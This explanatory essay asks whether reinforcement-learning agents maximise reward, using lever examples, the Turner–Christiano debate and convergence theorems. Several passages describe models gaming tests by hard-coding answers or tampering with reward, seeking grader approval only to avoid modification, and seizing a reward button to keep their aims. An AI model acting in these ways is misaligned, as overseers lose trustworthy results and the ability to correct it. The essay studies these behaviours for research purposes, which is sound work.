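# Do learning agents maximise reward, or is maximisation only an idealised limit?

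## What it can mean to say that an agent maximises reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by trial and error. An agent acts and receives a number called the reward, which a learning rule uses to change how the agent acts next time. Researchers have trained programs this way to play backgammon and Go and, more recently, to write software. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same equations to model how animals and people learn. Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics, starts from an agent's choices among gambles and treats them as maximising the expected value of a quantity called utility, without modelling how the agent learns.

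Textbooks in both fields describe the agent as a maximiser. But people who call a rat, a shopper or a language model a maximiser can mean quite different things, some much easier to establish than others. A small example is enough to show the differences.

### A box with two levers

Suppose a box has two levers, and the left one gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull. The right lever has a 20% chance of being good, in which case it always gives 1. Otherwise it always gives nothing. One pull of the right lever shows which kind it is. *Why wait?* (2026), a paper on the timing of decisions in biology, economics and machine learning, analyses a problem of this form with general rewards in place of these numbers.

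The reward is the payoff from a single pull. The return is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward that arrives *k* pulls from now is then multiplied by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as choosing left nine times in ten. Strictly, reward maximisation means choosing the policy with the highest expected return.

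Many learners also keep a value estimate for each lever, a running guess at what pulling it is worth. After each pull a learning update moves the guess part of the way towards what actually happened:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose the value estimates are 0.5 for the left lever and 0.2 for the right, the step size is 0.5, and pulling the right lever gives a reward of 1. The right lever's estimate rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6, and a learner that always pulls the lever with the higher estimate now switches to the right. In problems with more than one situation, the estimate covers the whole expected return from that point on, so a chess position that gives no reward now can still have a high value. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making rewarded actions more likely, and can work without value estimates.

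However, a learner with estimates of 0.5 and 0.2 would never pull the right lever if it always took the action that looked best. It has to explore, meaning that it sometimes takes a different action to find out more. Exploring lowers expected reward by 0.3 on the first pull, but it brings a 20% chance of gaining an extra 0.5 on every later pull, an expected gain of 0.1 per pull. Those later gains add up to 0.9 when γ is 0.9, so exploring is well worth it, but only to about 0.23 when γ is 0.7, which is less than the 0.3 given up. Exploring breaks even when γ is 0.75.

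Now suppose that after a thousand pulls the experimenter switches the updates off. The agent is left with a fixed policy, perhaps simply "pull right". It would keep pulling right even if someone unplugged the payout counter, because the counter no longer affects what it does. The training process consists of the rewards, the updates and the exploration, and the trained agent is the result. The essay *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the success metric, which is the output of the reward function, from the target states that the learned policy leads the agent to pursue.

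### Two kinds of short-sightedness

An agent is short-sighted when it ignores later rewards. In the box, an agent with γ below 0.75 never uses the right lever, and this is optimal under its own discounted objective.

Trained networks can show the same thing. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) describes transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, trained under several objectives. Training on final outcomes produced behaviour closest to a policy that plans over all the remaining steps. Training on a one-step reward, with γ at 0, produced behaviour closest to a rule that looks one step ahead. As the experimenters raised γ, the trained policies moved away from the one-step rule and became closer to the far-sighted policy somewhere between 0.50 and 0.70. The short-sighted behaviour therefore reflected the objective rather than a failure of learning.

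A learning rule can also be short-sighted by treating payoffs as fixed while its own changes are moving them. In a second box, the left lever pays 0.8 − 0.6*x* and the right lever pays 1 − 0.6*x*, where *x* is the share of recent pulls that went to the right lever. The right lever always pays 0.2 more, so a rule that shifts pulls towards whichever lever currently pays better ends up pulling right every time. It then earns 0.4 per pull, whereas pulling left every time would have earned 0.8.

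Psychologists call this kind of shifting melioration. A discount factor near 1 does not prevent it by itself. If the learner keeps no record of *x*, its estimate of the future is the same after either pull, so it never counts the harm that a right pull does to later payoffs against the right lever.

### Reward and utility

Reward is different from utility. A utility function ranks outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists whenever an agent's preferences among gambles meet four conditions. The agent must be able to rank any two gambles (completeness) and must not rank them in a circle (transitivity). Mixing two gambles with the same third one must not reverse their order (independence), and for any three gambles in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one (continuity). When an agent makes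 choices over time, a utility function ranks whole histories, whereas reward is assigned to a single step because the learning rule needs it at that step.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when a reward function can stand in for a set of preferences. The hypothesis in their title, due to Richard Sutton, is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. They proved that this holds, for rewards that depend only on the latest step, exactly when preferences meet the four conditions and a fifth that lets utility build up one step at a time:

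u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

Here *t* is one step, *h* is the history that follows it, and the discount may differ from step to step.

In the lever example, an ordinary wish can break the fifth condition. Someone has two pulls and wants to pull each lever once, in either order. A utility function can represent this by assigning 1 to left-right and right-left and 0 to the other sequences. Rewards that depend only on the lever pulled cannot, because preferring left-right to left-left requires a higher reward for the right lever, while preferring right-left to right-right requires a higher reward for the left. The usual repair is to let the agent observe which lever it pulled last, so that the reward can depend on that too.

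Other goals are harder to express as rewards. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) note in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that completeness requires ranking goods that some philosophers think have no common measure, and that independence rules out certain attitudes to risk. Designers accept both restrictions when they write a reward function, whether or not they realise it.

Reward can also serve as evidence about utility. Everitt and Hutter, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describe a chess agent that does not know at the start which board positions are worth reaching and infers this from the rewards it receives. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposes something similar for animals and people. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent both learns from reward and pursues it. De Font-Reaulx argues that natural agents use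 the reward signal only to learn, as evidence about a value that the mind represents and pursues. If the counter on the box jams and registers 1 on every left pull although no coins drop, the left lever becomes more attractive to an agent that pursues the number on the counter. An agent that treats the number as evidence of coins, and knows about the jam, has no reason to change levers.

### Four claims in one sentence

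"The agent maximises reward" can mean any of the following.

- (a) Design objective: maximal return is what the designer wants from the agent.
- (b) Limit: learning approaches the policy with maximal return, given enough time and the right conditions.
- (c) As-if description: the agent's behaviour is what one would see if it were maximising.
- (d) The agent's own aim: the trained agent itself is after reward.

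Claim (a) is the easiest to establish. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the agent's goal as finding the policy that maximises reward over time, which states a problem rather than a fact about the agent. Murphy's survey of the same name, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), rightly attributes the goal in practice to a user, who defines the reward function to encourage some behaviour. The evidence for (a) is the reward function and what the designer intended by it.

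A designer's wish for maximal return implies very little about what the learner will achieve. Suppose the right-hand lever is the better one, but a learner that never explores starts with estimates of 0.5 for the left lever and 0.2 for the right. It will pull the left lever for ever and earn half the maximal return. Sutton and Barto make the point in the field's best-known textbook, in a passage that Abel and colleagues quote: "Trying to maximize a quantity does not mean that that quantity is ever maximized."

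Establishing claim (b) requires a proof or, failing that, long simulations, along with a list of the conditions under which it holds. In the first box, a learner that explores less and less often, without ever stopping, will settle on the better lever. One that explores on a fixed tenth of its pulls will estimate the payoffs correctly but still sometimes pull the worse lever. Even where (b) holds, it doesn't tell us what the agent does at any particular time. A learner that eventually reaches the optimum may spend much of its first hundred pulls on the worse lever, and (c) is false of it over those pulls. Abel and colleagues object to picturing learning as a search that finds a solution and then stops. If the payoffs keep drifting, the learner may have no fixed policy to converge to, even though the designer can still want maximal return.

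We test (c) by comparing the agent's behaviour with what maximisation would predict. A clockwork arm that always pulls the right-hand lever satisfies (c) perfectly if that lever happens to give the most reward, even though the arm has no aims, has never learned anything and may not have been built to earn reward. Economists often require only this of their models. But (c) can become true of everything. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that any fixed, deterministic policy that depends only on the current situation is optimal for a reward of +1 for following it and −1 for departing from it. So (c) has content only once someone has specified the reward, or at least a narrow class of rewards, that the agent is supposed to be maximising.

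MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, quantify this kind of claim. They pick a utility function, model how agents with every level of competence at pursuing it would behave, and measure how much better the best-fitting model predicts the actual choices than random guessing does. If an agent with two options picks the better one 80% of the time, the best-fitting model's predictions have an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for random guessing, so the agent scores 0.19. An agent that always picks the better option scores 0.69, and so does one that always picks the worse, because the score reflects how unlikely the performance is to be an accident.

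Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reply that such a score only measures the fit between a formal model and a system. The problems they raise also arise with the levers. If both levers give the same reward, every policy is optimal, so random pulling is indistinguishable from pursuit of reward. If the right lever gives more, an agent that always pulls it fits "maximise reward" and "pull the right lever" equally well. Their argument seems correct, and it limits (c). Behavioural fit can favour one stated hypothesis over another where their predictions differ, but it cannot identify the agent's one true goal.

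To test claim (d), we need situations in which aiming at reward and merely earning it lead to different actions. Suppose the lever that gives more reward was red throughout training, and afterwards someone swaps the two levers' colours and puts up a sign saying so. A policy of pulling the red lever now picks the worse one, while an agent that aims at reward and can read the sign picks the better one. The two had identical records before the swap. An agent can also aim at reward when (c) is false, since a false sign could mislead it into earning less than it could.

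In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) build a test for language models on this principle. They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader (the process that scores a model's outputs) rewards. They train two copies of a model on invented documents that imply opposite things about the grader's preferences, set those preferences against what users or developers want, and measure how far the copies' behaviour differs. They instil the beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

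Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that policy-gradient training does not in general produce reward optimisers. It uses a different criterion, counting an agent as a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. The agent need not represent reward internally, whereas Højmark and colleagues require it to. An agent trained to go for the counter, but with no beliefs about it, would meet Turner's criterion and fail theirs.

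A high score in training is weak evidence for (d) on either definition. Mallen and Shlegeris point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) that several quite different motivations produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. A model might want reward for its own sake, or it might want something else and seek the grader's approval only to avoid modification or to gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, since both follow the grader while it is watching. Their behaviour diverges once the grader can no longer affect anything the model cares about, because a model that sought approval only as a means then has no reason to keep seeking it.

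## The argument from how learning updates work

Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the field as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Near the start of *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner quotes this definition and rejects the inference that any agent trained by reinforcement learning must seek reward. He writes that he drew this inference himself even after a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, and he advises others who draw it to check the mathematics.

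### Where reward enters the update

The mathematics is short for REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method. Take the box with two levers again, and suppose that the right lever is the good kind, so that it gives 1 while the left gives 0.5. The policy consists of a single number, *h*, and it pulls the right lever with probability *p*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

After each pull, the learning rule adjusts *h*:

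after a right pull: new h = h + step size × reward × (1 − p)

after a left pull: new h = h − step size × reward × p

Suppose *h* starts at 0, so *p* is 0.5, and the step size is 0.5. If the agent pulls right, *h* rises to 0.25 and *p* to about 0.56. If it pulls left, *h* falls to −0.125 and *p* to about 0.47, so pulling the worse lever makes the agent more likely to pull it again. The rule strengthens whatever the agent just did, and does so more when the reward is larger, without comparing the two levers. But the agent is equally likely to pull either lever, so the average change in *h* is +0.0625, which equals the step size times the slope of expected reward. Over many pulls, the updates move the policy towards the better lever.

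So the training process moves towards higher reward, but the policy is only *h* and the formula for *p*, which doesn't include reward. A large neural network has billions of numbers in place of *h*, and some of them could come to encode predictions about reward, though the update rule doesn't require this.

### From updates to aims

Turner gives the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends and takes a bite. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. If none of those thoughts was about reward, there was no thought about reward to strengthen. Turner accepts that a person who kept thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be could come to care about reward for its own sake, but he argues that this is one of many possible paths.

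He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he corrected this because it is not true in general. Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and it can build new computations as well as strengthen old ones. The argument still holds, because under the revised description the new computations need not be about reward either.

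Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot works out what the button does. Turner asks why it would press the button. Training has strengthened its routines for spotting rubbish and picking it up. Pressing the button would train it to keep pressing the button, and a robot that steers towards clean rooms has a reason to avoid that, just as people who understand addiction have a reason to avoid drugs. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says the robot might still want control of the button so that nobody could change its aims, which he calls power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

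The update rule therefore doesn't imply that a trained policy is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, one that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In his view, theorems about convergence to an optimal policy don't imply this either, because they assume a learner that tries every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy without learning to predict the results of its actions. PPO, which developers often use on language models, is one such method.

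However, the robot story assumes that the robot already cares about clean rooms, which is why it refuses to press the button. If the same training had made it care about button presses instead, it would press the button. The update rule allows either outcome, so the question becomes which one training is likely to produce.

### Whether training selects for reward-seekers

Turner argues that training need not produce agents that want reward, even if it keeps whatever earns the most reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced animals that want food, sex and company. Similarly, if a maze gives reward only at the exit, and the exit is the only red object, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching exits and for reaching red things.

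Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the best objection in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that an agent that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to favour the first policy over time. For example, a robot that pursues the button press can save a trip to the bin by sweeping dirt under the rug if its supervisor never looks there. Christiano also thinks evolution and human motivation are weak evidence here, because human brains do much besides search for policies that earn reward.

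Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, replied that an agent might come to want to complete the task from its first few examples, in which task and reward coincide. If it also understands its own situation, it could then avoid experiences that would change what it wants. According to Christiano, this works only if reward matches task completion perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden similarly argued that an AI trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by asking itself which action the human will rate highest. Byrnes answered that other pressures can outweigh a slight advantage. For example, regularisation, which penalises some networks more than others, could favour a policy that gets slightly less reward.

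Nobody in this exchange measured how often reward and task diverge during training in ways that the policy can predict, though the disagreement depends on it. If they never diverge, training favours neither agents that pursue reward nor agents that pursue the task. If they often do, Christiano is surely right that training will reward exploiting the difference. But an agent can exploit it without wanting reward. In a room with rugs, a robot that simply has a habit of sweeping dirt under them gets as much reward as one that models its supervisor. Pursuing reward itself becomes an advantage when the differences are many and varied, because one general aim then works better than a long list of habits.

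### Reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues published the best-known defence of reward maximisation as a general principle, *Reward is enough*, in 2021, a year before Turner's essay. They propose that the many abilities people count as intelligence all serve a single end, maximising reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, crack them, remember where it buried them and bluff about where its stores are. On their account, the choice of reward hardly matters. In a rich enough world, an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects might need to understand tides, persuade people to help it, invent quarrying machinery and start a pebble company.

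"Reward is enough" conflicts with Turner less than its title suggests. Its hypothesis is about the abilities an agent needs to get high reward in a complex environment, and Silver and colleagues describe it as agnostic about the nature of the agent. A squirrel, for example, could have all of these abilities while wanting only nuts, not reward. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful learning agents will acquire these abilities in practice. They give examples, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, but no theoretical guarantee, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. In terms of the four claims, the hypothesis is an as-if description and the conjecture is a loose form of the limit claim.

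Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues directly against the hypothesis. One of Silver and colleagues' examples is a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness and so learns to handle utensils and to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov points out that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the children. This is a serious design problem, but it hardly counts against the hypothesis, which is about abilities, because destroying them would also take perception and planning.

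Glukhov's examples from economics are more troublesome. The typical innovator can expect little or no personal gain, and crime usually pays worse than the alternatives. One can defend reward maximisation by counting a sense of calling or personal fulfilment as part of the innovator's reward, but Glukhov argues that it then becomes impossible to say what innovators are maximising or how they would know. This is the old difficulty with as-if claims about an unspecified reward. The crime example is weaker because it treats lifetime income as the reward, which Silver and colleagues never do. Glukhov also doubts that people could learn such rewards by trial and error, since few found enough companies to estimate what founding one is worth. This objection does weaken the conjecture about learning, at least for rare and important choices.

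### Agents that plan

A model-based agent predicts the results of its actions and uses those predictions to choose among plans. If it ranks plans by predicted reward, reward affects its choices, and an argument about model-free updates no longer applies. Turner grants this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. He doubts that any real trained system is developing into AIXI.

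AlphaZero is a harder case. Its reward is 0 until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. To choose a move, it searches through possible continuations and evaluates the positions it reaches with a neural network trained to predict the result. With unlimited search, every line would run to the end of the game and the true result would replace the network's estimate, so AlphaZero can be described as pursuing reward. It can also be described as pursuing the network's estimate, because in any real game the search mostly stops long before the end. Both descriptions seem right, for different amounts of search. Turner's criterion doesn't distinguish between them, because winning at Go is both the task and the reward, and no legal move brings one without the other.

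Outside board games, what a planner pursues depends heavily on what its reward model has learned to predict. In the earlier example, a box's counter jams and registers 1 although no coins drop. A planner will rate jamming the counter highly if its model predicts the counter's readings, but not if its model predicts reward from coins. Before the first jam, both models fit the data equally well. Planning also makes the model's mistakes more harmful, because the search looks for the plan the model rates highest, which may be one it has badly overrated. The agent then gets much less reward than the model predicted.

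An agent may also predict reward and use the prediction for something else. Someone who knows that eating sweets while working will strengthen a bad habit may leave them in the drawer for that reason. The model-based reply refutes any general claim that trained agents never pursue reward. It establishes that a planner pursues reward only where it ranks plans by predicted reward. Engineers can check this for a planner they wrote, but it's much harder to check for planning that a network learned in training.

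### The people who choose the algorithms

Another reply is that the whole system of researchers, code and training runs aims at high reward, whether or not the policy inside it does. Researchers plan, and they compare algorithms by how much reward the resulting policies earn, along with how quickly they learn and how many tasks they can handle. They then discard the algorithms that do badly.

This reply bears on Turner's argument, which relies on agents that never try the most rewarding option. Researchers often see such an agent as defective, and better exploration methods exist to correct it, so each generation of algorithms may miss less reward. However, researchers mostly select algorithms by their scores, as training does, and a robot that wants clean rooms can score the same as one that wants the button pressed. The reply therefore strengthens the design-objective claim and supports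 the limit claim, but it doesn't settle what the agent itself aims at.

### Whether capability brings coherence

Perhaps systems become maximisers as they grow more capable, whatever their training rule. Krueger (2019) named this idea the convergent rationality thesis in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*. In the comments, he worded it more carefully as the claim that unbounded increases in a system's capability drive unbounded increases in its rationality. By rationality he means roughly a tendency to choose actions for their consequences.

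Krueger's test case is an image classifier trained to be accurate. Some images are ambiguous, so better predictions alone won't get it to 100% accuracy, but changing the test set to contain only one kind of image would. In Krueger's experience, ordinary classifiers don't pursue such solutions even when they have the opportunity, because they are blind or indifferent to them. If the strong form of the thesis is right, a classifier with enough capacity and training pressure would start to pursue them.

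One argument for the thesis is that irrationality tends not to survive when agents can redesign themselves. A commenter on the post imagines an agent that is rational except that its makers have made it certain that 51 is prime, though it is 3 × 17. If this agent builds a successor, it has no reason to give it the same fixed certainty, because it expects any competent reasoner to discover that 51 is prime. The successor does the division and finds that 51 is not prime. Krueger gives more weight to the possibility that, for a complex enough task, the simplest solution training can find is a network that runs its own goal-directed search. He also worries that designers' restrictions may not fully hold. A commenter gave an example from OpenAI, where researchers trained simulated robots without internal memory and came to believe that some were storing information in the position of their arms.

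Krueger counters that rationality looks largely like a design choice, since engineers can build agents that are short-sighted or that reason from a fixed and faulty model. People are capable yet still seem highly irrational. He suspects that self-improvement will never get past certain limits, just as repeatedly adding 1 to a number never reaches infinity. In the same discussion, Byrnes suggests that a system's aims may drift as it learns or rewrites itself, with nothing pushing them towards maximisation.

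Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives little support to either side. Krueger had mentioned it as a possible reason to think that rational agents are fitter, and the AI researcher Rohin Shah answered that it is vacuous in this setting, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. Shah still expects goal-directed systems, because people want things done and such systems are the means they know how to build. Krueger rightly wanted to keep that prediction about what people will choose to build separate from his own thesis, which is about what systems become regardless of those choices.

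Some critics reject both the claim that training pushes agents towards maximisation and the claim that maximisation is the end point. The view that a capable agent's behaviour all serves one fixed utility function is sometimes called strong coherence, and Turner's replies to Christiano show why someone might deny it. He describes policies in early and middle training as collections of heuristics, some crude and some sophisticated, that are activated by particular situations, with no single objective that the whole network reasons about. Whether such collections merge into one objective as training continues is an empirical question, and Krueger's examples are too few to answer it.

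Even a proof of the thesis would not show that agents pursue reward, because coherence is about how consistently an agent pursues its aims, whatever they are. A perfectly coherent robot could fill bins for centuries and never let anyone near the button. Showing that agents pursue reward would still require Christiano's argument, or something like it, about which aims training favours.

### What Turner changed

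By 2025 language models were often gaming their tests, and people asked Turner whether this had refuted his view. He replied by separating three claims: that reward is not the optimisation target by definition, that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals, and that systems trained with reinforcement learning will not primarily optimise the reward signal. He stands by the first two and thinks the evidence so far supports the third, but he considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022.

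The first claim is conceptual, and the REINFORCE example is enough to establish it. Finding a policy that pursues reward would not overturn it, because the claim was only that the definition doesn't guarantee one. The second claim is partly conceptual and partly empirical. The algorithm determines what reward does inside an update, but whether reward expresses what designers want depends on how they use it. Often it doesn't express what they want. In reward shaping, for example, designers give small extra rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning, without valuing those steps for themselves. AlphaZero's +1 for a win, however, closely matches its designers' goal.

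The third claim is empirical, and Turner has withdrawn an argument for it. He had reasoned that pursuing reward could become an agent's main aim only if it took hold early in training, when the agent would have no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen. A robot tidying a blue room, he wrote, has no more reason to start out thinking about reward than about blue walls. But a language model is trained on a vast amount of text, some of it about reinforcement learning, before its own reinforcement learning begins. On its first task, it could reason about what the grader rewards, score well, and have that reasoning strengthened by the mechanism Turner described. He had noted in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. He now adds that a model may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward, and behave accordingly, and that developers could probably train a model to prioritise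 reward if they tried. He still predicts that ordinary training will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser.

For language models, this withdrawal removes much of the reason to expect aims tied to the task to become established first, so the third claim now depends on observation.

Which observations are relevant depends on Turner's distinction between reward optimisation and specification gaming. A model that is asked to write a function but hard-codes the answers the tests check for is gaming the specification. A model that overwrites the code computing its reward, or searches for whatever input its reward model scores highest, is optimising reward. People call both reward hacking, which Turner thinks is why so many readers believed specification gaming refuted him. The distinction is real, because a model that has simply learned to make tests pass will hard-code answers even when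 no reward is being computed.

It fits awkwardly with his original definition, though, because hard-coding the answers earns reward without doing the task, which a reward optimiser is supposed to prefer. His later criteria for a decisive test avoid the problem by also requiring an attempt to influence the reward signal. That makes the claim easier to defend, and the rarity of reward tampering in experiments supports it, but the criteria would miss a model that cared a great deal about its score and saw no way to tamper. Turner acknowledges that choosing actions because they earn reward is also reward optimisation, and that when he wrote there was no reliable way to test for it. A model's written reasoning is not conclusive evidence, because a model that writes that some step will get a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its training text,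 treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for itself.

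## When reward learning reaches the maximum: the mathematical conditions

Mathematicians have proved that several learning algorithms approach the policy with the highest return. Each proof depends on assumptions about the environment, how the learner explores, and how it stores what it has learned. The proofs concern the training process, so they hold whether or not reward becomes the trained policy's goal.

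### Q-learning with a table

Q-learning keeps a table with one value estimate for each action in each state, where a state is a situation as the learner records it. Each entry estimates the return from taking that action now and acting optimally from then on. After every action, the learner moves the entry for that action part of the way towards a target:

target = reward + γ × highest estimate in the next state

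Only one possible table, the table of true optimal values, has every entry equal to its expected target. An agent with this table can act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest entry.

*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) shows that the estimates converge to these true values with probability 1. The theorem requires finite numbers of states and actions, bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1, and outcomes that depend only on the current state and action. The learner must also try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes for each state-action pair must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

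The step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both requirements. The step sizes 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast. Suppose that a lever always gives a reward of 1, that its estimate starts at 0.2, and that γ is 0. With these step sizes, all the updates together remove only half of the initial error, so the estimate never gets past 0.6. If the step size is fixed and the rewards are random, the estimate never settles.

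Regehr and Ayoub's proof constructs an imaginary environment from the learner's records. Taking an action there replays one of the past times the learner took it. At every moment, the learner's table contains exactly the optimal values for this imaginary environment, which approaches the real one as the records grow. So even a half-trained Q-learner has solved a maximisation problem, but for the imaginary environment rather than the real one.

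The theorem covers only the learner's estimates. As with the two levers, the learner's behaviour becomes optimal only if exploration also fades, slowly enough that it still tries every action infinitely often. Turner's objection that a real agent trying every action would soon destroy itself applies fully here, because after an irreversible mistake the learner can't go back and try the other actions.

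### Limited data and shared parameters

No learner has infinite time, so the speed of convergence matters too. *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (Szepesvari, 1997) gives a bound on the error after *t* steps. When the discount factor γ is high, the bound shrinks like 1/t^(R(1−γ)), where R is the probability of sampling the rarest state-action pair divided by that of the most common. With γ at 0.9 and even sampling, the exponent is 0.1, so halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many steps. If the learner samples the rarest pair half as often as the most common, halving the bound takes about a million times as many.

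This is an upper bound, so a particular learner may do much better. The speed of learning also depends on the step sizes. Szepesvari's result is for step sizes tied to how often the learner has tried each action, such as 1/*n*. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves a bound for step sizes that shrink more slowly. If the step sizes shrink like 1/t^0.8, the bound on the squared error eventually shrinks almost like 1/t^0.6, and γ no longer appears in the exponent. At that rate, halving the typical error takes roughly ten times as much experience.

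Problems like chess have too many positions to list in a table. Designers instead use function approximation, a formula with adjustable parameters that gives an estimate for any state, including those the learner has never visited. In the linear version, the formula multiplies each feature of the state and action by a weight and adds the results, so changing one weight changes the estimates for many states at once.

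Researchers long believed that the weights in linear Q-learning could grow without limit. Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that they stay bounded if the learner explores in a suitable way, and Liu and colleagues then worked out how quickly the weights reach the bounded region. Bounded weights can still produce a bad policy, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is much weaker than the one for tabular Q-learning, where the estimates reach the optimal values.

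More data may not help. For example, suppose the right lever is better in one room and the left lever is better in another, but the features don't indicate which room the learner is in. No choice of weights can then produce the better action in both rooms. Liu and colleagues' theorem also doesn't imply that the learner will find the best weights available to it.

### Policy gradients can take too long

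The best-understood policy gradient method keeps a separate score for every action in every state and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The formula for *p* in the REINFORCE example is softmax for two actions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) builds on a proof by Agarwal and colleagues that this method converges to the optimal policy. Mei and colleagues showed that the number of updates needed to get within ε of the optimum is proportional to 1/ε. Both results assume exact gradients, which means that each update uses the true average effect of small changes in the policy, with no sampling noise.

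A rate of 1/ε sounds fast, but it hides a constant that depends on the environment. Li and colleagues constructed environments in which the constant is enormous. The policy starts by choosing all actions equally often, every state is equally likely to be the first, no state has more than three actions, and the gradients are exact. Even so, getting the average value within 0.07 of the optimum can take at least this many updates:

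(c₁ / step size) × S^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

Here S is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The exponent is itself exponential in 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that count towards the agent's objective.

The basic problem already appears in the two-lever example, where the average change in *h* is the step size × 0.5 × *p*(1 − *p*). With a step size of 0.5, this is 0.0625 when *p* is 0.5, but only about 0.0025 when *p* is 0.01. An action that has become rare therefore recovers very slowly, even if it is the best one. Li and colleagues' states form a chain, in which the best action in one state depends on how well the policy acts in others. Until the policy has improved in those other states, the updates can make the best action rarer, and the learner has to reverse that change afterwards.

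The delays compound along the chain. Ignoring constants, the number of updates each state needs is at least the number needed by the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If one state needs 1,000 updates, the state two places later needs at least about 32,000, the state four places later 5.6 million, and the state six places later 13 billion.

These environments are deliberately hard, and the theorem requires a very large number of states, so policy gradients may usually be faster than this. Still, the theorem shows that we can infer almost nothing from a convergence proof alone about what a policy will look like after any feasible amount of training.

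Li and colleagues' bound doesn't apply to the natural policy gradient, which rescales the updates so that the probabilities of rare actions don't change so slowly. With exact gradients, the number of updates it needs doesn't depend on the number of states and grows only with the square of 1/(1−γ). Li and colleagues see this as a reason for the success of PPO, which builds on the natural gradient. That seems plausible, but in practice a learner has to estimate the value of its rare actions from the few times it has tried them.

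*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that the existing proofs assume a limit on how sharply the log-probability of an action can change with the parameters, and that standard neural networks rarely satisfy this condition.

### Updates that follow no objective

All of these results assume that the learner follows the gradient of the return, which many popular methods don't quite do. The correct gradient of the discounted return has two discounts. One reduces the weight of rewards that arrive long after an action. The other, γ^*t*, reduces the weight of an action taken at step *t*, so later actions count for less. With γ at 0.99, an action at step 500 would count for less than 1% as much as the first one, and most of a long episode would teach the agent very little. Implementations therefore tend to leave out γ^*t*.

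In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

Their example has two states. In the first, one action leads to the second state and the other ends the episode. In the second, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. The agent chooses the useful action with probability *p*₁ in the first state and *p*₂ in the second, and each probability has its own score, θ₁ or θ₂. The expected updates without γ^*t* are:

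update to θ₁ = γ × p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂

update to θ₂ = p₁ × p₂(1 − p₂)

If these were the slopes of a single smooth function, changing θ₁ would affect the slope in θ₂ as much as changing θ₂ affects the slope in θ₁. Here the first effect is p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂), and the second is γ times that. With γ at 0.9 and both probabilities at 0.5, the two effects are 0.0625 and 0.05625. They are equal only when γ is 1, so for any lower γ the updates do not follow the slopes of any single function.

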